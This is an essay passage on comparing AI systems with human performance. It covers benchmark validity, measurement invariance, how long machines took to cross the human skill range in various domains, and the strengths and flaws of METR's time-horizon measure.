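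The distinction could be used to excuse any failure, since a machine's defender can always blame the test. Firestone proposes treating each excuse as a hypothesis and testing it by removing the suspected obstacle to see whether the failure disappears. Excuses for people need the same check. Firestone also warns against the habit of comparing machines in poor conditions with an idealized human who is skilled, rested and attentive.

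How much a tester should correct for depends on the purpose of the comparison. A psychologist who wants to know whether networks see the way people do should remove the effects of label lists and blurry screens. A hospital choosing between a program and a tired doctor on a night shift should not correct for the tiredness, because it would affect the doctor's work there too.

### When a test is named after an ability

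Even under fair conditions, a test may not measure the ability it is named after. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Melanie Mitchell argues that a machine can outscore people on a benchmark called "reading comprehension" without being better at reading comprehension. Mitchell calls such names wishful mnemonics, because they describe what the makers hope the test measures. The machine's training data may have included the questions or many similar ones. The machine may also use accidental clues, like a program that recognized skin cancer in photographs partly by the ruler doctors had placed beside the tumour.

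An experiment by Funke and colleagues shows that people and machines can have equal scores without equal abilities. They drew patterns of straight lines and asked people and a standard neural network whether one of the shapes was closed or had a gap. People were right 88.4% of the time and the network 99.95%. Psychologists think people solve this task by following the whole outline. Funke and colleagues then trained a second network that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to contain the outline. It was still right close to 90% of the time, about as often as people. It often succeeded by detecting the loose end of a short line, which in these drawings appeared only when the shape was open.

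The first network did not seem to depend on that clue, but it had not learned what people mean by "closed" either. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when Funke and colleagues changed the thickness or colour of the lines. People scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black. The network was better than people on drawings exactly like the ones it had trained on, so anyone who saw only the original scores would have concluded that it was better at the task. Tests that vary the questions in ways that should not matter can expose this kind of difference, and Mitchell asks for more of them.

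Mitchell adds that a score may not predict what a machine does outside the test the way it does for people. For example, someone who passes the bar exam for lawyers is very unlikely to make up court cases, so the examiners don't need to test for that. A language model can pass the exam and still make up cases, because skills that go together in people need not go together in a machine. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention three American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented.

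### Tests calibrated on people

Sühr and colleagues turn this into a general argument against using human psychological and educational tests on AI. A psychologist who builds a personality test writes questions for a particular population, tries them on a sample, and keeps those whose answers vary together as the theory predicts. The resulting test is valid for that population. They compare using such a test on a language model to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot is dead.

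They write the answer to question i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ·ξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait that the test should measure, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is noise. A test has measurement invariance if people and machines with the same level of the trait would give the same distribution of answers. If it doesn't, equal scores can stand for unequal traits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score equals 10 + 8ξ for people and 44 + 2ξ for machines. A person and a machine that both score 50 then have trait levels of 5 and 3. Gaining one more level would add eight points to the person's score and only two to the machine's.

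Personality tests are their clearest real example. On a common questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, human averages for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66, close to the middle. Many questions come in opposite pairs, and the scoring reverses one question in each pair. A model that strongly agrees both that it is talkative and that it is quiet gets a 5 and a 1, for an average of 3. Its score looks like a typical person's, although its answers contradict each other. Earlier work by Sühr and others found this pattern in language models.

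To establish measurement invariance, a researcher would estimate the constants separately for people and for models, using many of each, and check whether the two sets of estimates agree. That requires a population of models, and nobody has settled which models belong in it. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals.

The argument is strongest for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality or intelligence, and weaker where the score itself is what matters. Someone who wants a column of figures added correctly needs to know how often the total is right, not whether the person and the machine share a trait called numeracy. The relative difficulty of tasks can also be partly similar for humans and machines, as it was within each of Wang and colleagues' puzzle families, though not across them. A shared scale may therefore work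 for one narrow kind of task but not for a mixture.

Even two models with equal average scores on a test that mixes subjects can have very different strengths. MMLU contains 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so a plain average over questions gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry. Extra training in law therefore raises a model's overall score much more than extra training in chemistry.

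Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. When other researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and a similar benchmark, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. However, Sühr and colleagues argue that rankings are stable only among models that learned from the same data. People and models learned from different data, so a model that beats a group of people on one task may lose to them on a closely related one.

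### A wider sample of people and abilities

Sühr and colleagues would start again with tests made for AI. Google DeepMind instead tries to improve the human comparison. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparing machines with people on ten broad faculties. Eight are building blocks, including perception, memory, reasoning and attention. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

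Their proposal addresses many of the faults described above. Each faculty gets several tasks in different formats, so that one accidental clue cannot decide the result. The tasks stay secret to keep them out of training data, and an outside party checks them. Some tasks should be easy for people and others test the limits of human ability. People and machines get the same instructions and tools. The human sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, and the result for each faculty is the percentage of that sample that the machine outperforms.

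This would be a clear improvement on a single annotator or a handful of graduate students, but Burnell and colleagues offer it as a starting point. They found large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking. Equal access to tools is also hard to arrange. If a machine can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures memory, but a machine without its tools is not the system people will use. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system and give people the same tools.

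The framework does not remove the objection of Sühr and colleagues either. Its list of faculties comes from research on people, and Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to a machine's real-world performance. For decisions about a particular use, they recommend also testing the machine on that work.

### Is there a single human level?

Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. It would outscore at least half of the sample on each faculty, but very few people could do the same on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. They are positively correlated in people, so the true share is larger, but probably still far below half.

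Katja Grace raised a similar difficulty for the idea of human-level AI in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015). She observed that if a machine's skills improve at different rates, many of them will be far beyond human level by the time the last one catches up. Arithmetic is the obvious example. In an invented case, a machine overtakes people at ten skills, one each year. It is still worse than people at something until the tenth year, and by then it has been ahead at the first skill for nine years. It is never equal to people at everything at once. If "human level" means having every human skill, a machine reaches it only when its weakest skill catches up, and most of the change may have come earlier.

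In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further and deny that intelligence has a single level. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make.

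Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person scores 50 on each of two kinds of task and a machine scores 90 on one and 30 on the other. With equal weights, the machine wins by 60 to 50. If the second kind counts twice as much as the first, they tie at 50, and if it counts three times as much, the machine loses by 45 to 50. A tester could report any of these results honestly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that people would do badly on a list of tasks drawn up by dolphins.

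The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) took the milder view that different strengths and weaknesses make comparisons between machines and people less meaningful in many cases. On the strict view, a ridiculous error does not prove that a machine lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test also does not show that a machine has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in a person.

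The weights are not always arbitrary, however. An employer can weight tasks by how often they come up or how much mistakes cost, and those weights give a definite answer about whether the human and the machine are equally able on those tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument rules out equality in general, but not equality on a stated set of tasks.

Such equality can be useful even if the machine works in a completely different way. Suppose that a program and a radiologist each find 90 of 100 tumours in scans drawn at random from a hospital's records (these numbers are invented too). That result matters to the hospital whether or not the program "sees" anything, but the hospital should also compare which tumours each of them missed. If they missed the same ten, using both would find no more, but if they missed different ones, together they would find all 100. Strange intelligence makes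 different mistakes more likely, so equal scores may be a reason to keep both. The hospital would also have to test the program again after buying a new scanner, since a change that a radiologist hardly notices could affect the program as badly as thicker lines affected the network.

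## How long do machines take to pass from beginner to expert level?

The time a machine takes to pass from the bottom of the human range to the top affects how much warning people get. The forum discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* argues that the width of this range determines how long AI could be capable enough to change the economy but not yet capable enough to threaten human survival. Machines took about half a century to cross the range in chess. On science tests, language models seem to have gone from average to expert level in less than three years.

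### A tiny distance or a long one

In *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a much longer line, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. He called the distance between the two people "tiny, in the space of brain designs", because they have the same brain parts, perhaps with minor genetic differences.

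The essay is about brain design and gives no dates, but many readers drew a conclusion about speed from it. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gives the example of an AI that reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030. For all anyone knows, it could then match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts replied in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) that chess programs had taken about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to cross the human range, though he added that the crossing took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history.

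### Where the range begins and ends

AI Impacts later timed several crossings. For each domain, the last column of the table gives the longest crossing that a list compiled in 2020 could have shown, given when machines entered the range.

| Domain | Lower end | Upper end | Time taken | Longest possible by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner's rating, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 years | 63 years |
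| Go | Better than beginners, before 1987 | Best human player, 2017 | Over 30 years | Over 33 years |
| Draughts | Probably beginner level, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | About 38 years | About 64 years |
| StarCraft | Beats a recent learner, 1998 | Beats a strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years | 22 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained people, 2012 | One trained annotator, 2015 | 3 years | 8 years |
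| Diabetic retinopathy | No beginner level; near experts, 1996 | Level with eight eye doctors, 2016 | 20 years | 24 years |

The dates when machines reached expert level are mostly better documented than the dates when they reached beginner level. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses as its end date the year the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above Kasparov's 2851 and the human record of 2882 that Magnus Carlsen set later. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating. The start date comes from a chart by Moravec that gives no source, though an error of a few years would matter little to a crossing that took 49 years.

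*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) had to rely on informed guesses about the early programs, which had no ratings because they did not play in tournaments. The evidence for draughts is weaker still. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, Arthur Samuel showed his program on television in 1956, and IBM's share price reportedly rose after shareholders saw it, which "weakly suggests" that it played at least as well as a beginner. At the expert end, the program Chinook never beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, but drew six games with him before cancer forced him to withdraw.

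Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, based the lower end of the range on private conversations with people who write programs to play the video game. The upper end is a 5–0 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional who apparently finished thirteenth in that year's championship circuit. That is high professional level, although Korzekwa's table calls it "superhuman". The two ends also come from different games, the original StarCraft and StarCraft II. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, reports that many observers credited AlphaStar's win to faster and more accurate control than any person could manage. Anyone who agrees with them would say that AI reached the upper end later.

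The choice of people matters most when machines pass from beginner to expert level quickly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the beginner level at the median score of five untrained people, who scored between 74% and 89% with no time limit. The network AlexNet passed that median, 81%, in 2012. Using the lowest score instead would move the start date to about 2011, and using the highest would move it to some time after AlexNet.

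The upper end is a trained annotator's error rate of 5.1%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project prompted by AI Impacts, treats that rate as average human performance. It sets beginner level at about twice that rate and superhuman level at half of it. By its definitions, machines went from beginner to superhuman level between 2013 and 2017.

Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson 2018) compares programs with eye doctors, who on average detected 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. A program from 1996 detected 88.4% of cases but cleared only 83.5% of healthy patients, so it would have raised more than three times as many false alarms as the doctors. Google's 2016 program detected 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. The two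 programs are 20 years apart, although Johnson gives the time as "about ten years". The first program was already close to expert level, so the case covers only the top of the human range.

### Which domains get onto the list

AI Impacts warns that most of its examples, and the ones it knows best, are board games, so slow progress from beginner to expert may be less common elsewhere. It left out poker and arithmetic because it had not looked at them closely enough. For further research, it asked about "intellectual skills where machines have surpassed humans", which excludes any skill in which machines are still between beginner and expert.

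Games with long records probably have an unusually wide range of human skill, because players form clubs and keep ratings for games at which they can improve for years, but not for tic-tac-toe. Rating systems such as Elo were built to separate human players, so they make it easy to see when a program reached each level between beginner and champion. They do not lengthen the time between those levels, because a program passes a given beginner and a given champion on the same dates under any scale that ranks the players correctly.

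Outside board games, data on machines at beginner level is often missing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that developers tested poker programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs. The project could date only the 18-year climb from "better than average" in 1997 to an unbeatable program in 2015, and only for one form of the game. For the television quiz Jeopardy!, AI Impacts found that IBM's Watson went from the lower champion level to beyond the best champion in two or three years. Its figure of at least ten years for the whole human range depends on a guess about how far champions are above beginners.

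### The cut-off problem

The date of the list also limits which crossings it can include. A list compiled in 2020 can include a crossing of up to 70 years if machines entered the human range in 1950, but of at most eight years if they entered it in 2012. If a crossing that began in 2012 takes as long as the one in chess, it will end in 2061, too late for the list to include it.

In this invented example, machines enter five domains in each of six years. Each year's five domains take them 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 years to go from beginner to expert level, so progress never speeds up.

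| Year machines enter (invented) | Domains finished by 2020 | Average time of finished domains | Finished within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5 of 5 | 25 years | 1 of 5 |
| 1970 | 5 of 5 | 25 years | 1 of 5 |
| 1980 | 4 of 5 | 20 years | 1 of 5 |
| 1990 | 3 of 5 | 15 years | 1 of 5 |
| 2000 | 2 of 5 | 10 years | 1 of 5 |
| 2010 | 1 of 5 | 5 years | 1 of 5 |

Someone who lists only finished domains will conclude that crossings have become five times as fast. The last column corrects this mistake by including unfinished domains and giving the share of each group that finished within the same period.

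Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each case for as long as it was observed. In the example, all 30 domains spent at least five years in the human range, and 24 (80%) stayed longer. Of those 24, researchers can follow 20 to year 15, and 15 of the 20 (75%) remain in the range after that year. They can follow 12 to year 25, and eight of the 12 (67%) remain after that. Multiplying these shares leaves 40% unfinished after 25 years, so the median crossing time is 25 years, which is correct. The median for the 20 finished domains alone is only 15 years.

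Sorting machines' completed crossings from beginner to expert level by the year they ended can make later crossings seem slower, even if the pace hasn't changed. There were no electronic computers before the 1940s, so a crossing that ended in 1960 took at most 20 years, while one that ended in 2017 could have taken more than 70.

The contrast between 49 years for chess and three for ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that machines now pass from beginner to expert level faster. A fair test would also need domains where machines reached beginner level around 2012 but had not yet reached expert level. AI Impacts placed robots in the "fumbling and slow" part of the human range on some manipulation tasks, and Alexander thought in 2017 that self-driving cars had stalled between the worst and the best human drivers. Neither case can be included yet because neither has a starting date.

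The same caution applies to benchmarks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes that individual benchmarks saturate increasingly quickly. This may well be true, but a benchmark from 2023 that had saturated by 2025 cannot have taken more than two years. A researcher could check by calculating the share of all benchmarks launched each year that saturated within two years.

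### Language models since 2022

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, is the most direct attempt to estimate when language models reached both beginner and expert level. The lab added groups of people, treated as if they were models, to a statistical scale that ranks models and benchmarks together. On technical and scientific tests, the trend line for leading models passed the average person in December 2022, skilled people from other fields in February 2024 and experts in the field in May 2025. The lab projected that models would reach top performers, such as Olympiad medallists, in October 2027.

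By these dates, machines took two years and five months to climb from average to expert level. On the lab's scale, the distance from expert to top performer equals the distance from average to expert, so a climb that ends at a typical expert covers only half the range. The whole range up to top performers would take almost five years.

Most groups have only two to four human scores. The lab also removed eight of 38 benchmarks, mainly because they were easy for people and hard for AI. When it included them, the average person ranked above the experts, because average people had mostly taken the easy tests and experts the hard ones. The dates therefore come from a selected set of tests, in which those that are harder for people are generally harder for machines too.

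Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that AI systems that have passed expert baselines have repeatedly taken one to two years to do so from well below expert level. This estimate excludes every domain in which AI systems have not yet passed experts. On GPQA, a set of doctorate-level science questions, experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model 39%, and models passed the experts within about a year. GPQA does not provide a useful lower end for the human range. On its Diamond subset, skilled people from other fields scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so even a program that picks answers at random would be expected to score within that range.

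At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, machines went from the silver-medal standard to a perfect score in two years. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score, but they needed days of computing, and experts first had to translate the problems into formal language. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, enough for gold, working from the ordinary text within the human time limit. In July 2026, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored all 42 points, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. Everyone who enters this contest is already far better at mathematics than the average person, so these two years cover only progress near the top of the human range.

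For programming, only the date when machines reached expert level is clear. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 of 600 points at the 2026 informatics Olympiad, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, while the best human scored 498.27. In these two contests, AI matched or beat the top performers more than a year before the lab's projected date.

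These cases are evidence that machines don't always need decades to cross the human range, at least on problems with definite answers. But they don't suggest that machines cross it in a day, since even going from average to expert took more than two years and many model releases.

### Why people might vary so much

Grace, writing for AI Impacts, argues that the similarity of human brains is weak evidence that an engineer who can build an ordinary mind is close to building a brilliant one. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to improve on the best brain. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part will improve it. A brain-dead person's brain may also have almost the same structure as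 a living person's, yet nobody thinks it would be easy to raise an AI from the first level to the second.

This argument weakens attempts to infer the speed of AI progress from human biology, whether they predict that machines will pass from beginner to expert level quickly because human brains are similar, or slowly because human performance varies widely. Cases with known dates are more direct evidence, but years are a poor measure of engineering effort. A well-funded industry can do in two years what a few researchers could not do in twenty.

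Alexander thought that mutations left the main puzzle unsolved, because the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still seemed far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He considered three other explanations:

- Human ability may really vary enormously. On an invented scale, he gave a chimpanzee 20 points, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that took five years to reach 20 points, and kept the same pace, would need another 37.5 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. If the village idiot scored 198 instead, it would need six months.
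- A machine may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that its overall performance falls within the human range. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people but coped worse with ice or animals on the road. Alexander still found it surprising that the average should land among human scores so often.
- Brains may be built for activities such as seeing and moving, and handle chess only through a clumsy workaround, like a child who builds a calculator out of blocks inside a computer game. People would then differ widely at chess because some have much better workarounds than others.

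Alexander preferred the first explanation, but the available measurements do not settle it. On one common index of brain size relative to body size, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold versus threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to person is larger as a difference (5 versus 2). Yudkowsky's line has no units, so the same problem applies to his claim that the distance between two people is tiny.

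The explanation from specialized brains predicts that people differ little at old skills such as sight, so machines should cross the human range quickly in those skills and slowly in abstract subjects. Machines took three years to cross it on ImageNet and 49 years in chess, as predicted. Driving, which depends on sight and movement, was an exception when Alexander wrote, and language models' rapid progress in science and mathematics is one now.

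## What does measuring machines by human working time show?

A model can reach expert level on one test within two years and still fail the next, so how fast models seem to improve depends on the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to solve this problem by placing tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the scale, presents it as a remedy for two faults of ordinary benchmarks, which saturate early and use tasks selected because current models fail them. The scale addresses saturation better than it addresses task selection.

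### From task times to a time horizon

The first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, mostly in software. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about three seconds, converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR paid professionals with an average of about five years of experience to attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

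Each model then attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes people time t, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then simply (h/t)^β. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

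t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is two hours and β is 1 (invented numbers), the model has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 2 × (1/4) hours, or 30 minutes. If β is 0.6 instead, the curve is shallower and the 80% horizon falls to 12 minutes, although the 50% horizon is still two hours. Among real models in the first suite, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which led METR's measurements in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

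A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the machine works, since machines usually finish much faster. The machine's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks and isn't 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

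### The estimates so far

On the first suite, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) had one of about an hour. Over those years the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, then measured some of the same models again.

| Model | 50% horizon, 170 tasks | 50% horizon, 228 tasks | Change |
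|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

After METR updated its task suite, the older models looked weaker and the newer ones stronger, although the models themselves had not changed. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. A change of testing software explains a little of this. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without a rigid rule for choosing tasks.

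In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, warns that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is much longer than 16 hours, so the one-week estimate depends heavily on the new long tasks.

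### How the choice of tasks and people moves the horizon

One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR, says that METR's staff mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. The author accepts that this could cause selection bias, even though the staff try to make tasks equally fair to people and machines.

Leaving out tasks that models can already do lowers the horizon. Suppose a model always passes or always fails each task, and designers drop half of the tasks it passes at every length, which halves its odds of success. If β is 1, its 50% horizon also halves, but if β is 0.6, the horizon falls to less than a third. The same filter therefore distorts the result more when the curve is shallower.

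Leaving out tasks that will stay out of reach for many years has the opposite effect, but only later. When the suite is new, models fail both these tasks and the chosen ones. Two years on, models pass many of the chosen tasks, but the suite lacks the harder ones they would still fail. Together, the two omissions make early models look too weak and later models too strong, which exaggerates growth. The exaggeration is probably smaller over the whole period since 2019, because METR added the shortest tasks to measure old models and wrote them without looking at how any model performed.

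The form of the tasks also favours machines. Most tasks in HCAST, the largest part of the suite, need no images, because current models are better with text. To see how far the longer tasks were from ordinary work, METR scored each one for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a limited number of guesses or surroundings that change while the machine works. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among HCAST tasks of similar length, the success rate fell by about eight percentage points with each extra point. METR chose features it expected to trouble current models, so the list may exaggerate the penalty for messy work.

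The human times have their own selection effect, because METR counts only people who succeeded. Participants could give up on hard tasks, and most had to stop after eight hours. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a programmer who wrote one of the tasks compares two hypothetical tasks. One takes 1 to 10 hours and the other takes 1 to 100, with all times in each range equally likely. If only people who finish within eight hours count, both tasks are assigned about the same length. A model that solves the second task then gets too little credit, and its horizon is underestimated.

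*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* acknowledges this bias but defends the rule because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as boredom or pay that rewarded moving on. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

For the longest tasks, the errors are mostly in the opposite direction. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human times for only five of them. METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates will tend to be ones that researchers overestimated, just as the best of ten similar models tends to be a lucky one. These overestimates raise the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction would lower Claude Opus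 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, although METR is very unsure of the size and can't rule out that it should be zero.

No task was longer than 30 hours, so few results constrain the far end of the curve, and results on easy tasks can move it. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. A few long tasks can affect the horizon just as much. Leaving out METR's published tasks cut it to about seven hours, mainly because the model had done very well on some public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

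### Where the human and machine curves cross

A horizon at a fixed success rate does not show whether a machine does better than people, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. METR paid participants for up to eight hours per task, but their 50% horizon, calculated the same way, was only about an hour and a half. GPT-5 had passed that by August 2025. METR considers the human figure artificially low because the way it paid participants caused many of their failures.

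*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an analysis from early 2026, compares human and machine success rates at each task length instead. A machine performs at human level or better up to the length where its success curve crosses the human one. The curves crossed at about 4.5 hours for GPT-5, so the model was more reliable than METR's participants on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, they crossed at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years.

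In the analysis, Claude's human-level horizon drops to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that METR's human curve gives.

The reason is easier to see when success is plotted in log-odds and each step along the task-length axis is a doubling, because both curves then become straight lines. With each doubling, people's log-odds fell by 0.38 and Claude's by 0.40, so the lines are almost parallel. The published figures imply that Claude's log-odds are about 0.76 higher than people's on a one-minute task. That lead shrinks by only 0.02 with each doubling, so it lasts for 0.76/0.02 = 38 doublings. The table keeps Claude's line fixed and makes the human line less steep.

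| Fall in people's log-odds per doubling | Doublings before the lines cross | Task length at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 (METR's participants) | 38 | About 520,000 years |
| 0.36 | 19 | About one year |
| 0.32 | 9.5 | About 12 hours |
| 0.25 (50% success at 16 hours) | 5.1 | About 34 minutes |

Changing one slope by 0.02 reduces the result from half a million years to one year. Rounding the slopes accounts for the difference of more than 300,000 years between the first row and the published result. At the published crossing, tasks are more than 200 million times longer than any in the suite, and both Claude and the people would succeed less than once in 100,000 attempts. Claude's shallow slope also partly reflects a weakness, since the model did slightly worse than its predecessors on short tasks.

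The analysis warns against relying on the 444 billion figure and calls for better human results. Its forecasts change much less than its horizons when the human group changes. It projected that machines would outperform METR's participants at every task length by September 2026, and the better-motivated people by the end of December. These dates also need caution, because they come from fitting a small number of models with a curve that rises to infinity. Comparing machines with people at each length is still reasonable, but it would give steadier answers if researchers reported who leads at lengths they have tested, such as one hour or eight hours, instead of where two fitted lines meet.

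### "Against the METR graph"

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart of rising horizons has too many flaws to support any meaningful conclusion. METR did not comment on the article before publication, but its staff have answered most of the objections elsewhere.

Witkin is most critical of the human times. METR recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and a typical task has only about three successful attempts. Participants were paid by the hour, so slow workers earned more, and only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed. But the pay scheme also encouraged people to give up on long tasks, which shortens the recorded times. Participants were also unfamiliar with the projects they worked on. On four problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If an expert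 could do in one hour what took METR's participants five, a five-hour horizon exaggerates how much expert work the machine can replace.

METR agrees that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. In the test on METR's own software, the models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The horizon therefore measures tasks by how long they take newcomers, and a reader who takes it as the time experienced staff would need will expect too much from the machine.

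Witkin also objects to the tasks. No model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. About a third of the HCAST task families that Witkin could check had published solutions, which models may have memorized. METR responds to the first point that progress was just as fast on messy tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half.

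To test for memorization, the programmer who contributed a task repeated the analysis with only the private HCAST tasks and METR's very short ones. The forecast date for month-long tasks moved back by half a year, or by two years if the trend used only recent models. One of METR's authors replied that so few tasks leave very wide error bars. The test makes it unlikely that memorization created the whole trend, but it can't rule out a smaller effect.

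METR's staff also tried the method in other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models processed screen images poorly. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These results count against the suspicion that the growth is peculiar to software, but they also mean that a horizon is hard to interpret unless the field is named.

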